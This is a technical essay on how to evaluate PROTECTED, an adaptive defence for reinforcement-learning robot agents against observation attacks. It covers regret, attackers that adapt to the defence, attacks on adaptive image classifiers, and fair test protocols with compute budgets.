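The second expression assumes that the attacker doesn't change and that the agent has had time to find its best policy. One score is enough for a frozen agent, because its expected return is the same in both situations, but an adaptive agent needs two. The Protected† score estimates the first-encounter return of PROTECTED as Liu and colleagues published it, because their agent starts with equal probabilities. Belaire and colleagues are therefore right to use it to estimate how PROTECTED would do against an unfamiliar attacker, though it may understate what a frozen agent could do with the same five policies.

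Which agent is preferable depends on how long the attacker stays. Suppose that an adaptive agent averages $a$ during its first $n$ episodes and $b$ afterwards, while a frozen agent averages $F$ throughout, with $a<F<b$. The adaptive agent has the higher total return once the number of episodes exceeds

$$N=n\,\frac{b-a}{b-F}$$

Under PA-AD on Walker2d, Protected† scored 4,480, the full PROTECTED 5,803 and A3B 4,931. If the search took 800 episodes, PROTECTED's total reward would overtake A3B's after about 1,210 episodes, including the search. The figure would be about 1,740 on Hopper and 870 on Ant, and on HalfCheetah PROTECTED would never overtake A3B. These estimates are rough because the full method's scores come from a separate experiment with different attackers. They are also probably too high, since the search seems to take fewer than 800 episodes on most tasks and the agent improves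 during it.

A car that passes an altered road sign at speed needs a good first-encounter return. Sharing returns across a fleet would help later cars but wouldn't prevent the early crashes. The repeated-encounter return is the relevant one for a sorting robot with a tampered camera, because the robot repeats a short task all day, dropping a parcel does little harm, and a scanner further down the line can report whether each parcel arrived. The robot would need a good first-encounter return if the parcels held glass or chemicals.

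Some deployments need both a good first episode and later improvement, and PROTECTED could be changed to suit them. Instead of starting with equal probabilities, EXP3 could put most of the initial weight on the policies that did best against the training attackers and leave each of the others a small chance, so that the agent can still discover that one of them is better. Its first episode would then be almost as good as that of a well-chosen frozen agent, and it could still improve if the attacker stayed. Neither group tested such a version.

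## What happens when the attacker responds to the adaptation?

PROTECTED's best scores depend on an attacker that attacks the same way in every episode while the agent adapts. A human attacker, or an attacking program that also learns, could notice the agent's new behaviour and change the attack, so the agent would have to adapt again. Liu and colleagues tested attacks that switch on and off, but neither they nor Belaire and colleagues tested an attack that reacts to the agent's choices. Theory and similar experiments on image classifiers give some idea of what such an attacker could do.

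### The order of moves

Researchers usually test a frozen agent by training an attacker against it, and the agent can't change in response. In PROTECTED's test, the agent responds last. The researchers train the attacker and hold it fixed, then give the agent many episodes to find the policy that copes with it best.

The side that moves last has an advantage. Suppose an agent has two policies. P earns 6 under attack X and 1 under attack Y, while Q earns 1 under X and 6 under Y. If the agent commits to P first, the attacker picks Y and the agent earns 1. If the attacker commits to X first, the agent settles on P and earns 6, even though the policies and attacks are the same in both tests.

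Training a new attacker after the agent has settled on P only partly solves the problem. P's score would fall to 1, but an agent that can still adapt would then move to Q, so neither 6 nor 1 predicts what the agent earns when both sides keep reacting.

### An attack on the whole policy set

Liu and colleagues do discuss how to attack an agent that adapts. Their attacker solves

$$\min_{\nu}\ \max_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\omega}\big[J(\pi,\nu)\big]$$

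where $\omega$ ranges over mixtures of the policy set, so the inner maximum is the return of the best policy in the set against the attacker $\nu$. To train this attacker, researchers repeat two steps. They find the policy that currently earns the most, then adjust the attacker with SA-RL or PA-AD so that this policy earns less. An attack that ruins one policy and spares another scores badly on this objective, because the agent would simply use the other one.

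The attacker knows all five policies and knows that the agent will choose among them, so the test is demanding. But the objective assumes that the attacker stays fixed and that the agent has finished adapting. An attacker that expected to face the agent for only ten episodes would do better to lower the average return of all five policies, because the agent would still be trying most of them.

Liu and colleagues don't say whether the 108 attackers behind each of their main PA-AD scores were trained on this objective. If those attackers specialised in attacking a single policy, the agent could have avoided much of the damage by switching to another. Its published scores would then be too high even for a fixed attacker.

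Belaire and colleagues train one PA-AD attacker per policy and sample among these attackers. They credit this scheme to the PROTECTED paper, but that paper describes how the agent samples its policies, not how to sample attackers. If both sides draw uniformly and independently, an attacker meets the policy it trained against in only one episode out of five on average. This is probably a weaker test than a single attacker trained against the whole set of policies.

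Belaire and colleagues didn't try two other planning attacks on PROTECTED, because both learn against a fixed policy. The strategically timed attack calculates when altering the observations will do the most harm, and the critical point attack estimates how much an alteration would reduce the score several steps later.

### An attacker that randomises

An attacker can cancel the benefit of adaptation without reacting to the agent. If it tosses a coin before each episode to choose between X and Y, P and Q both average 3.5, so the agent can learn nothing useful from its returns. A frozen agent that picks P and Q equally often then scores as well as an adaptive one. If the attacker always used X or always used Y, adaptation would raise the frozen agent's score from 3.5 to 6.

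This is an instance of the minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory. Write $J(\omega,\nu)$ for the average return of a mixture of policies, and let $\nu$ be any attacker that may choose its method at random before each episode. Then

$$\min_{\nu}\max_{\omega}J(\omega,\nu)=\max_{\omega}\min_{\nu}J(\omega,\nu)$$

The left side is the fully adapted agent's return against the worst such attacker. The right side is the highest worst-case return that a frozen mixture of the same policies can guarantee. Because they are equal, adaptation can't improve on the best frozen mixture in the worst case. (The theorem holds exactly for finite tasks, and simulated robots meet its conditions only approximately.)

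The attacker defined in the PROTECTED paper can randomise in this way because it draws a random seed at the start of each episode. An ordinary PA-AD attacker applies the same rule in every episode, so PROTECTED's scores under PA-AD may be well above its worst-case score.

None of this contradicts the main aim of Liu and colleagues, which is to get higher returns against attackers weaker than the worst case. Adaptation also has a practical advantage, because the agent doesn't need to know the right mixture before the test. Choosing that mixture in advance for a frozen agent requires good guesses about the attackers it will meet.

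### Attacks that switch on and off

Liu and colleagues also tested PROTECTED against changing attacks, but only on Ant. The attacker alternated between PA-AD and no attack. In one experiment it switched periodically, with periods from 100 to 1,000, and in one run the period alternated between 500 and 1,000. In another experiment, the attacker switched with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 every 50 test episodes.

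PROTECTED had a higher average return than two frozen baselines in all of these tests. Its weights shifted noticeably in each period under periodic attacks. They moved more erratically under random switching, though Liu and colleagues say the weights still converged to the policies with higher returns. The paper shows the results only as plots, so the size of the lead is hard to judge.

Liu and colleagues expected frequent switching to make adaptation harder, but PROTECTED's lead grew as the switching probability rose. An attack or a pause lasts 250 episodes on average at a probability of 0.2, but only about 63 at 0.8. The agent can hardly relearn its weights in 63 episodes, so its lead at 0.8 probably came from a policy that does reasonably well with and without an attack, which a frozen agent could also use.

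EXP3 is slow to respond to change because it adds up estimated returns from the whole test and never discounts old ones. In the earlier invented example, policy A earns 7,000 without an attacker and 2,000 under attack, B earns 5,500 and 3,800, and C earns 4,800 and 4,400. After 1,000 episodes without an attack, A's estimated total exceeds C's by 2.2 million on average. Each attacked episode then reduces this lead by 2,400, so the agent still favours A until the attack has lasted about 917 episodes. The agent could relearn faster if it gave less weight to old episodes, but its estimates would be noisier when the attacker was not changing.

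In these experiments, the timing of the attack never depends on the agent's weights. An attacker that watched the agent could wait until the agent relied on A before starting the attack.

### Why low regret can hide a large loss

The regret that PROTECTED is designed to minimise compares the agent with the best single policy on the attacks that actually occurred. This comparison is sensible if the attacker would have made the same attacks whatever policy the agent used. But if the attacker reacts to the agent, a different policy might have provoked different attacks, and ordinary regret doesn't account for this.

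Suppose an attacker waits until the agent has used A for 500 episodes, then attacks in every later episode of a 10,000-episode test. For simplicity, assume the agent uses A from the start, keeps using it for the first 500 attacked episodes, and uses C for the remaining 9,000. It averages 4,410.

| Policy used throughout | Average on the attacks that occurred | Average on the attacks this policy would have provoked |
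|---|---|---|
| A | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| B | 3,885 | 5,500 |
| C | 4,420 | 4,800 |

The agent earned only 10 less per episode than C, the best policy against the attacks that occurred, so its ordinary regret is tiny. But an agent that always used B would never have triggered the attack and would have earned 5,500 per episode, 1,090 more than this agent did.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret to measure this larger loss. In the notation used here, it is

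$$\mathrm{PolicyRegret}(T)=\max_{\pi\in\tilde\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(J(\pi,\nu_\pi^t)-J(\pi^t,\nu^t)\Big)$$

where $\nu_\pi^t$ is the attack that would have occurred in episode $t$ if the agent had used $\pi$ from the beginning. If the attacker doesn't react, $\nu_\pi^t$ equals $\nu^t$ and policy regret is the same as ordinary regret.

Arora and colleagues point out that an agent could even lower its ordinary regret by provoking its opponent. If one action always triggers a response that makes every option equally bad, an agent that keeps choosing it has almost no regret, because no alternative would have done better in those rounds, even though the agent has learned nothing about choosing well. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) makes the same basic criticism, that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. *Online Learning with Switching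 Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) also uses policy regret because it better reflects how the adversary responds to the player.

Low ordinary regret still guarantees a minimum average reward against an attacker that reacts. A series of attacks has the same average effect as one attacker that picks from that series at random, so some policy in the set must average at least the min-max value on the attacks that occurred. An agent with low regret earns nearly as much. In the example with A, B and C, the min-max value is 4,400 if the attacker can only switch one attack on and off. However, the guarantee applies only to the average over the whole test, and the agent in the example spent 500 consecutive episodes earning only 2,000.

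### No learning rule can guarantee low policy regret

Arora and colleagues prove that for any learning rule, some reactive adversary causes policy regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof uses an adversary that reacts only to the player's first choice. The adversary picks one action that the player has probability $p$ of choosing first. If the player chooses that action first, every action incurs the maximum loss in all later rounds. Otherwise no action ever incurs a loss.

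The player's ordinary regret is zero, since all actions have the same loss within any round. Its policy regret averages about $p$ times the maximum loss per round, because a player that had always used some other action would have lost nothing. PROTECTED starts with equal weights on five policies, so $p$ would be 0.2. Better learning can't reduce this regret, because it depends entirely on a choice the agent makes before it has any information.

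Another, more specific weakness of EXP3 is that an adversary that observes its past choices and their payoffs can run a copy of it to calculate its weights. The adversary can then set each action's loss equal to EXP3's current probability of choosing it. Whenever EXP3 starts to favour an action, that action becomes the worst one, so the probabilities return to being equal. With five actions, EXP3 loses about a fifth of the maximum in every round. If the player kept to a single action instead, its loss per round would shrink towards zero, because the adversary's copy of EXP3 would move its probability to the other actions.

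These results probably overstate the danger for a walking robot. The adversary in the proofs can assign any loss to each action, but an attacker that alters observations within a small budget can't. Such an attacker may be unable to make a robust policy fail, and it can't raise one policy's loss precisely without affecting the others. The proofs rule out a universal guarantee for PROTECTED, but they don't show how much a real attacker could reduce its return.

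A guarantee is possible if the adversary reacts only to the player's last $m$ choices. Arora and colleagues make the player keep each action for a block of more than $m$ rounds and learn from the block's average loss. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the adversary responds only to the current action, so most of the average reflects what would happen if the player kept using it. For EXP3, policy regret then grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ for ordinary regret.

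PROTECTED could use the same method by keeping each policy for several episodes, but the guarantee would be useful only in a very long test. With five policies, the best block length and an attacker that remembers one episode, the bound still allows an average shortfall of about 80 per cent of the maximum return after 800 episodes, and about 16 per cent after 100,000. The method also gives no protection against the attacker in the example above, which waits for 500 episodes, unless the blocks are longer than that.

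### Adaptive defences for image classifiers

Researchers have more experience with attacks on adaptive image classifiers. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine published defences again, using attacks designed for each one. Some of the defences change the image before the network classifies it, and others change the network's parameters or internal signals. The attacker had full knowledge of the defence, including any additional networks.

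The table shows seven of the nine defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Robust accuracy is the percentage of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. "Static" means the same network without the adaptive part.

| What the defence does at test time | Originally reported | New attack | Static | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilises the network's internal signals | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
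| Changes the image to weaken wrong predictions | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Changes the image to raise the network's confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Changes the image to look less like an attack | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Changes the image to restore its natural structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Changes the image to make predictions consistent | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
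| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Adding adaptation to an already robust network lowered its accuracy in four cases and left it unchanged in the fifth. The last two defences in the table improved on their static networks, which had no robustness of their own. But even the higher of their two accuracies, 33.7 per cent, is far below the 63 per cent of the best ordinary robust network that Croce and colleagues used for the defence in the second row. They conclude that none of the nine defences significantly improved on static ones, and in their conference slides they add that adapting a non-robust network gives less protection than adversarial training.

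Many of the original tests attacked the static network and then showed the resulting images to the adaptive one. But a standard set of attack programs returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the static network, so most of the supposedly attacked images were clean. For the defence in the first row, accuracy with this method was 60.9 per cent. It fell to 52.2 per cent when Croce and colleagues used altered images throughout, including those that had failed against the static network.

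The size of these drops doesn't predict what would happen to PROTECTED. The image defences had no correct labels to learn from during the test, whereas PROTECTED receives its true return after every episode. PROTECTED also only chooses among policies it trained beforehand, so under any given attack it can't do worse than the worst of them does under that attack. Most of the image defences start afresh for each image or batch, so they count as frozen under the definition used for agents here. The drops still show that testing a defence with an attack that doesn't account for its adaptation can make it look much stronger than it is.

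Belaire and colleagues argue that training a reinforcement learning agent against known attackers protects it from those attackers but not from new ones. As evidence, they cite work by Gleave and colleagues, who trained opponents to defeat an existing agent. An agent that adapts during the test may have the same problem each time the attacker changes.

### Corrupting what the agent learns

An attacker can also target the learning process. Wu, Jia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) on image classifiers that adjust to each batch of test images. Many of these classifiers rescale their internal signals by the mean and variance of the current batch. A few malicious images shift those statistics, and the network then misclassifies unaltered images in the same batch.

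An attacker who controlled 5 per cent of the batch could make the network give a chosen wrong answer for a chosen image more than 92 per cent of the time. The images came from ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The attack worked against six adaptation methods, and in most experiments the attacker didn't need to know which one the network used.

However, the attacker in these tests had unusually good access, and an outsider would probably do less well. The attacker knew the network's parameters and could see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. In the main tests it could also submit any valid image, even one that looked strange, although Wu and colleagues report that disguised images worked too.

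Wu and colleagues excluded methods that adapt to each image separately, because with those methods one image can't affect the prediction for another. PROTECTED carries information from one episode to the next, so an attacker can use one episode to affect later ones. In the standard setting the attacker can't falsify rewards, but it can influence them by choosing which episodes to attack. If it attacks only when the agent uses B or C, they earn 3,800 and 4,400 while A earns 7,000. A's lead over the next best policy grows from 1,500 to 2,600, and the agent should settle on A sooner. The attacker then starts attacking A as well, and the return falls to 2,000. The earlier rewards were genuine but misleading about how A would do under attack, because the agent had only seen A's rewards when it wasn't attacked.

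To do this, the attacker has to identify which policy the agent is using. It observes the robot's true state at every step, so it could probably identify the policy from the robot's gait, at least if the policies have different gaits. It also has to hold back while the agent learns, so it does less damage early on than it could.

As one defence, Wu and colleagues tried combining the batch statistics with statistics from training, which the attacker can't change. PROTECTED could similarly limit how far its weights move from a mixture chosen before the test. In the example, an agent that always kept at least half its weight on C would average 3,200 when the attacker switched to attacking A, compared with 2,000 for an agent that relied completely on A. But with no attacker, keeping that weight on C would reduce the agent's average from 7,000 to at most 5,900.

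## Which test protocols make the comparison fair?

The right test for an adaptive agent depends on what the researchers want to know. A car maker worried about the first attack needs a different test from a researcher comparing which training method produces the most useful set of policies. The table lists six test designs, which a tester can combine.

| Design | Question it answers | Main extra cost |
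|---|---|---|
| Freeze every method | Which agent does best when it first meets an attacker? | Choosing a policy before the test |
| Give every method the same selector | Which training method produces the best policies to adapt with? | Several policies per method |
| Report the return for several values of T | How long does adaptation take, and how much does the agent lose meanwhile? | Hundreds of test episodes instead of 50 |
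| Adapt under some attackers, score under others | Does adapting to one attacker help against another? | A second group of attackers |
| Retrain the attacker as the agent adapts | How well does the agent do against an attacker that also learns? | Many more attacker training runs |
| List adaptive methods separately | Which method is best among those tested in the same way? | Almost none |

### Freezing every method

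The researchers first train each method as its inventors intended. If an agent has several policies, they then choose one, or fix the probability of drawing each, using attackers that they won't use for scoring. From then on, they clear any recurrent memory and restore any parameters the agent has changed between episodes, so that nothing carries over. They train the scoring attackers last, against the frozen agent, because an attacker trained on the whole policy set wouldn't concentrate on the policy that the agent now uses.

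If the agent draws its policy at random, 50 test episodes give a noisy score. In the earlier invented example with policies A, B and C, the uniform random draw alone gives the mean score over 50 episodes under attack a standard error of about 144. The tester can remove this source of noise by running each policy for the same number of episodes and averaging the three means.

Freezing the agents removes the reward feedback and makes the score independent of T, but it doesn't equalise training. PROTECTED trains for 7.5 million steps on Walker2d, while Andam and colleagues gave each of their agents 2 million. Training can differ even when every agent is frozen. Li and colleagues followed RADIAL's official implementation and trained it for 4 million steps on three tasks, twice as long as the other defences. A fair test would match total training steps, or at least report them next to each score.

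Research on zero-shot generalisation, which tests agents in environments they never trained in, also forbids policy updates during the test. The rule makes sense there because the research measures what an agent can do on arrival. A test with this rule can't show whether PROTECTED works as intended, because Liu and colleagues designed it to adapt at test time.

### The same selector for every method

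In an equal-information comparison, each method supplies the same number of policies, and EXP3 chooses among them with the same starting weights, feedback and number of episodes. Liu and colleagues came close to this design when they tested a pool of older agents, but the pool had fewer policies than PROTECTED.

Most defences train only one policy, so the tester has to decide how to produce the others. Training the same method from five random seeds is easy, but the resulting policies may behave too similarly for the selector to gain much. It is better to vary the weight of the robustness penalty, which sets the balance between return without an attacker and return under attack. Andam and colleagues, who studied penalty-based defences, call this weight one of the most important settings in robust training. Training a method with five different weights would produce policies that range from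 fast but fragile to slow but robust.

Their results on Walker2d suggest how much a selector could gain from such a set. WocaR, trained without the extra penalty its inventors added, scored 6,403 with no attacker but only 185 under the strongest attack. RaC-Radial, a new variant of RADIAL that adjusts its penalty weight during training, scored 5,585 with no attacker and 4,644 under the strongest attack. An agent that adapted fully to each condition would score about 6,403 with no attacker, by using WocaR, and at least 4,644 under attack, by using RaC-Radial. PROTECTED's published scores on this task are 6,319 with no attacker and 5,803 under PA-AD. The attacked scores aren't comparable, because the two groups used different attackers and probably different versions of the simulator. But a selector with only two newer policies could plausibly match PROTECTED's score with no attacker.

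For a fair comparison, the five policies of each method should share one total training budget. Otherwise a method could win by training five times as long. The tester should also divide all returns by one maximum for the task before passing them to EXP3, and fix the learning rate before seeing any scores. EXP3 multiplies returns by the learning rate inside an exponential, so a rate that works for returns of about 3,000 may make the weights unstable when returns are twice as large.

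The design still favours methods whose policies suit this selector. An agent might adapt better through recurrent memory or by updating its network, and a test with EXP3 wouldn't show that. If the methods have their own ways of adapting, researchers can let each use its own and equalise only the feedback and the number of episodes, but they would then be comparing complete systems and could no longer attribute a difference in results to training alone.

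### The return as a function of T

A single score hides how long the agent took to reach it. The tester can instead start the agent with its initial weights, record the return of every episode in order, and report two values after 1, 10, 100 and 800 episodes. The first is the average of everything the agent has earned so far,

$$\bar R(T)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}R^t$$

and the second is the return that it would earn from then on if it stopped learning. If the tester plots both against T, a frozen agent appears as a flat line, apart from chance. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents to learn new tasks quickly, often reports results in a similar way, with the return plotted against the number of episodes spent on the new task.

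On tasks where a fall ends the episode, the tester should also count the falls during adaptation. An agent that walks a little slowly in all 100 episodes can have the same average as one that falls in ten of them and walks well in the rest. The number of falls matters more than the average for Belaire and colleagues' objection about cars.

Running 800 episodes for every condition and repeating the whole series many times would take a lot of computation. When the attacker is fixed, PROTECTED can be tested with fewer real episodes. Its five networks never change, so an episode's return depends only on the policy drawn and on chance. The tester can therefore record 200 returns for each policy under a given attacker, then simulate as many 800-episode EXP3 series as needed by drawing from those returns. This takes 1,000 real episodes per attacker, 200 more than a single real series. The method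 fails if the attacker reacts to the agent, if memory carries over between episodes, or if the agent updates its networks.

An adaptive method that retrains a network while the robot is walking may also be too slow to produce actions on time. Some tests of adaptive image classifiers account for this by supplying images at a fixed rate, so a slow method misses some of the images it could have learned from. A simulator normally pauses until the agent acts, so a simulated robot test would need a similar time limit.

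### Repeating the adaptation, not just the episodes

Since all the returns in one adaptation series share the same early luck, the tester has to repeat the whole series. Suppose a tester trains $M$ agents with one method, restarts the adaptation of each agent $R$ times, and scores $n$ episodes after each restart. The variance of the overall mean is then

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{adapt}}^2}{MR}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{MRn}$$

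where the three standard deviations describe the differences between trained agents, between adaptation series of one agent, and between episodes of one series.

For example, suppose an agent under attack settles on policy C (4,400) in four series out of five and on policy B (3,800) in the fifth. The standard deviation between series is then 240. If single episodes vary by 300, the precision of the mean for this one trained agent is as follows.

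| Series | Scored episodes in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 244 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 240 |
| 10 | 5 | 87 |
| 10 | 50 | 77 |

The usual formula would give a standard error of only 42 for the first row. Splitting the same 50 scored episodes over ten restarts reduces the true standard error by almost two thirds, but the agent has to adapt ten times.

To compare training methods, researchers also need several trained agents. In the PROTECTED paper, the gap between the median and the best of 21 WocaR agents under PA-AD suggests that the standard deviation between agents trained the same way is roughly 160 on HalfCheetah and 800 on Walker2d, if the scores are approximately normal. With a standard deviation of 400 between agents, testing five agents on ten adaptation series each gives a standard error of 182. Testing twenty agents on one series each lowers it to 105 and takes fewer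 test episodes, but requires four times as much training.

Papers often report the median agent because some training runs fail badly and would drag down the mean. If the runs are independent, the interval between the sixth-best and sixth-worst of 21 agents has a 97 per cent chance of containing the method's true median. Li and colleagues used 17 agents per method, for which the interval between the fifth-best and fifth-worst has a 95 per cent chance. Belaire and colleagues tested five agents per method, for which even the full range from worst to best has only a 94 per cent chance. With three agents, the full range has a 75 per cent chance.

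Six of 21 agents could fail completely without changing the median, so a reader who cares about safety also needs the score of a low-ranking agent, such as the third-worst.

### Different attackers for adapting and scoring

To find out whether adapting to one attacker helps against another, the tester can let the agent adapt to the first, stop its learning, and score it against the second. The table below shows this test for policies A, B and C from the invented example.

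| Condition during adaptation | Score with no attacker | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Under attack | 4,800 | 4,400 |
| No adaptation (uniform draw) | 5,767 | 3,400 |

A published results table would list only two scores for this agent, 7,000 and 4,400, both from matching conditions. Adapting without an attacker makes the agent perform worse under attack than if it hadn't adapted.

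The attackers used for adaptation should differ in type from those used for scoring. Two PA-AD attackers trained with slightly different settings may exploit the same weakness, so success against the second would be weak evidence of robustness to new attacks. A tester could let the agent adapt to Robust SARSA and PA-AD and score it under SA-RL, then rotate the three so that each is used for scoring once. Each adapted agent needs only about 50 further episodes per scoring condition. But the adapting agent still receives rewards that frozen agents don't, so it is best to give every method the same selector as well.

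Frozen methods also need this separation. In both of their 2026 papers, Andam and colleagues tried many training settings per method, ran the full set of attackers on the most promising agents, and reported the agent with the best results under attack. Because they used the same attackers to select the agent and to score it, the published score is probably somewhat too high. All their methods benefited from this, but those whose results varied more between settings probably benefited more.

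### How many attackers does a score need?

The best training settings for an attacker differ from one agent to another. Andam and colleagues tested 432 combinations of PA-AD settings against six defences and, for each defence, listed the 5 per cent (about 22) that produced the strongest attackers. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, the number of settings that two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The similarities were low, so the settings that worked best against one agent were usually not the best against another.

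A tester who tunes the attacker on one agent and reuses the settings may overestimate the robustness of the others. Belaire and colleagues trained the PA-AD attacker for the same 500 episodes against every agent on every task. If they also kept the other settings the same, some agents in their table may look robust because the attacker was badly tuned for them. The problem may be worse for an adaptive agent, since the best settings against one policy may not work once the agent has switched to another.

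Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers for each agent: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust SARSA. They say earlier work typically used 30 to 200, and complain that papers often don't report which settings they tried. The attack type also mattered. Across six defences and three tasks, Robust SARSA produced the lowest score in ten of 18 cases, SA-RL in seven and PA-AD in one, although PA-AD had the most attackers. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA-PPO scored 4,701 under SA-RL, 3,737 under PA-AD and 1,624 under Robust SARSA.

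This weakens the case for using PA-AD as the main measure of PROTECTED's robustness, as Liu and colleagues and Belaire and colleagues both do. Liu and colleagues called PA-AD the strongest attack available at the time and chose its settings from 108 attackers, but their Robust SARSA scores come from only 30 trained value functions. A larger search with Robust SARSA might lower PROTECTED's scores considerably, but it might also lower the other methods' scores, so its effect on the ranking is hard to predict.

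Such a search takes a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues needed 1,382 CPU-hours for one method on one task in their study of penalty-based defences. Eight methods took about 11,056 CPU-hours per task, or 33,168 for all three tasks, not counting the attacks used to select agents. A random search may need far less computation. Andam and colleagues tried random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings with Robust SARSA against PA-ATLA-PPO agents. None found a stronger attack than the full grid of 432 settings, but the larger searches came closer to the grid's strongest attack. For many comparisons, 56 well-spread settings per attack type may be an acceptable compromise.

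#### Summarising the results of many attackers

The lowest score among many attackers is the natural summary for safety, but it depends on a single attacker and tends to be too low when each attacker's score is noisy. If 108 attackers were equally strong, the lowest of their average scores would be about 2.5 standard errors below the true value. Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 857 over 50 episodes for PROTECTED on Walker2d, which would make the lowest score about 300 points too low. For WocaR, with a standard deviation of 173, the error would be about 60 points. Taking the minimum may therefore have lowered PROTECTED's score more than WocaR's. The tester can remove this bias by running the strongest attacker again on new episodes and reporting only the new score. Andam and colleagues reduced the noise by running every attacker for 1,000 episodes.

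The Advis paper also proposes reporting average performance against the worst few per cent of attackers, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). On Walker2d, Advis had the highest average against the worst 2 per cent or fewer. When the average included more attackers, an older defence, SA-PPO, performed better. A reader would therefore prefer Advis if they expect a determined attacker, but might choose SA-PPO if they expect ordinary ones.

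### Retraining the attacker as the agent adapts

Andam and colleagues call their attackers "adaptive", meaning that they trained a separate attacker for each agent. None of these attackers changes its behaviour in response to what the agent learns during the test. A fixed attacker favours an agent that adapts during the test, so a stricter test would let the attacker keep learning too.

The most thorough version treats the entire adaptation period as one long game. The theorem that lets an attacker treat a fixed agent as part of its environment doesn't directly cover an agent that learns. However, EXP3's next step depends only on its running totals, the policy it has drawn and the current episode's return. If the tester shows the attacker these values as well as the true state, the attacker again has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, at least if the policies have no memory of their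 own.

Training an attacker against an agent that adapts is difficult because each game is much longer. Liu and colleagues trained each PA-AD attacker for 5 million steps on Walker2d, which is enough for at least 5,000 episodes against a frozen agent. If the agent adapts for 800 episodes, the attacker sees the full effect of its strategy only after all 800. Five thousand such games would take 4 million episodes, or up to 4 billion steps, for one attacker. If compute grew in the same proportion, the search that took 1,382 CPU-hours for a frozen method would take 1.1 million. Even with ten adaptation episodes, it would take 13,820. These figures are probably too high, because an attacker also learns from the rewards within each episode and may not need to finish thousands of games, but the search would still take far more compute than an ordinary evaluation.

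A cheaper version proceeds in rounds:

1. The agent adapts to the current attacker for a set number of episodes, such as 100.
2. The tester holds the agent's weights fixed and trains new attackers against it.
3. The strongest new attacker replaces the old one, and the agent resumes learning from its current weights.
4. After several rounds, the tester reports the average return over all the adaptation episodes.

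Andam and colleagues took about 0.72 CPU-hours to train one PA-AD attacker. At that rate, training 56 attackers in each of five rounds would take about 200 CPU-hours for one agent. The test covers an attacker that responds every 100 episodes, but not one that plans ahead or changes its behaviour after each episode.

The tester can also write a simple rule for the attacker, such as waiting until the agent gives one policy a probability above 0.9 and then attacking that policy. This requires only one trained attacker per policy. A poor result for the agent would be strong evidence of a weakness, but a good result might only mean that the rule was badly chosen.

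### Separate lists and current practice

If researchers can't run any of these tests, they can at least rank adaptive and frozen agents separately. The adaptive list should state how many episodes each agent adapted for, what feedback it received, how many policies it had and whether the scores include the adaptation period. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, was stricter at launch and excluded defences that run an optimisation loop for each prediction. Such a loop can make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust.

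Ranking adaptive and non-adaptive methods in separate lists prevents a misleading ranking, but it doesn't show whether the adaptive method is better. If PROTECTED were the only entry in the adaptive list, it would come first whatever its scores, so that list is most useful when it also includes older defences with the same selector.

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 show no common practice.

| Paper | Treatment of PROTECTED | Reason |
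|---|---|---|
| Belaire and colleagues | Scores printed in grey on the robot tasks, with a second version that doesn't adapt | Adaptation gives an unfair advantage and is impractical where safety matters |
| Li and colleagues | Cited as an adaptive defence but not among the baselines | None in their description of the baselines |
| Andam and colleagues, on Advis | Neither cited nor tested | None |
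| Andam and colleagues, on penalty-based defences | Not tested | The paper covers only defences that add a penalty to the training objective |

Only Belaire and colleagues ran PROTECTED. Their treatment is the most informative because readers can see both versions and the argument for separating them. The Advis paper explains why it left out Belaire and colleagues' own method, which makes the lack of an explanation for PROTECTED more noticeable. Four papers are too few to describe the field, but they show that readers can't assume the "state of the art" in a table of robust agents includes adaptive ones.

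Both papers by Andam and colleagues divide defences into those that add a penalty to the training objective and those that train on attacked episodes. The Advis paper also compares methods by the extra samples and networks they need in training. Neither scheme covers what the agent may do during the test. A column for test-time feedback would show which methods use feedback during the test, and it would take almost no effort to add.

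### A worked protocol

The plan below compares PROTECTED with one frozen defence, such as RADIAL, on Walker2d at a budget of 0.05. The researchers would fix all settings in advance and apply every step to both methods. For the frozen defence, each "agent" is a set of five policies, each trained for 2 million steps with a different penalty weight. PROTECTED's five policies share the same total of 10 million steps, split in any proportion.

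| Step | Budget per method |
|---|---|
| Train ten agents with five policies each | 100 million steps |
| Train 20 attackers per agent, four against each policy, and use them to choose one policy for the frozen test | 200 attackers, 52,500 episodes |
| Train 56 new attackers against each agent's chosen policy and find the strongest | 560 attackers, 11,200 episodes |
| Score the chosen policy with no attacker and under its strongest attacker, on 200 new episodes each | 4,000 episodes |
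| Train 56 attackers against each agent's whole policy set and find the strongest | 560 attackers, 56,000 episodes |
| Record 200 returns per policy with no attacker and under that strongest attacker, then simulate 1,000 EXP3 series and report T = 1, 10, 100 and 800 | 20,000 episodes |
| Run three real series of 800 episodes per agent, with an attack that starts once one policy has a probability above 0.9 | 24,000 episodes |

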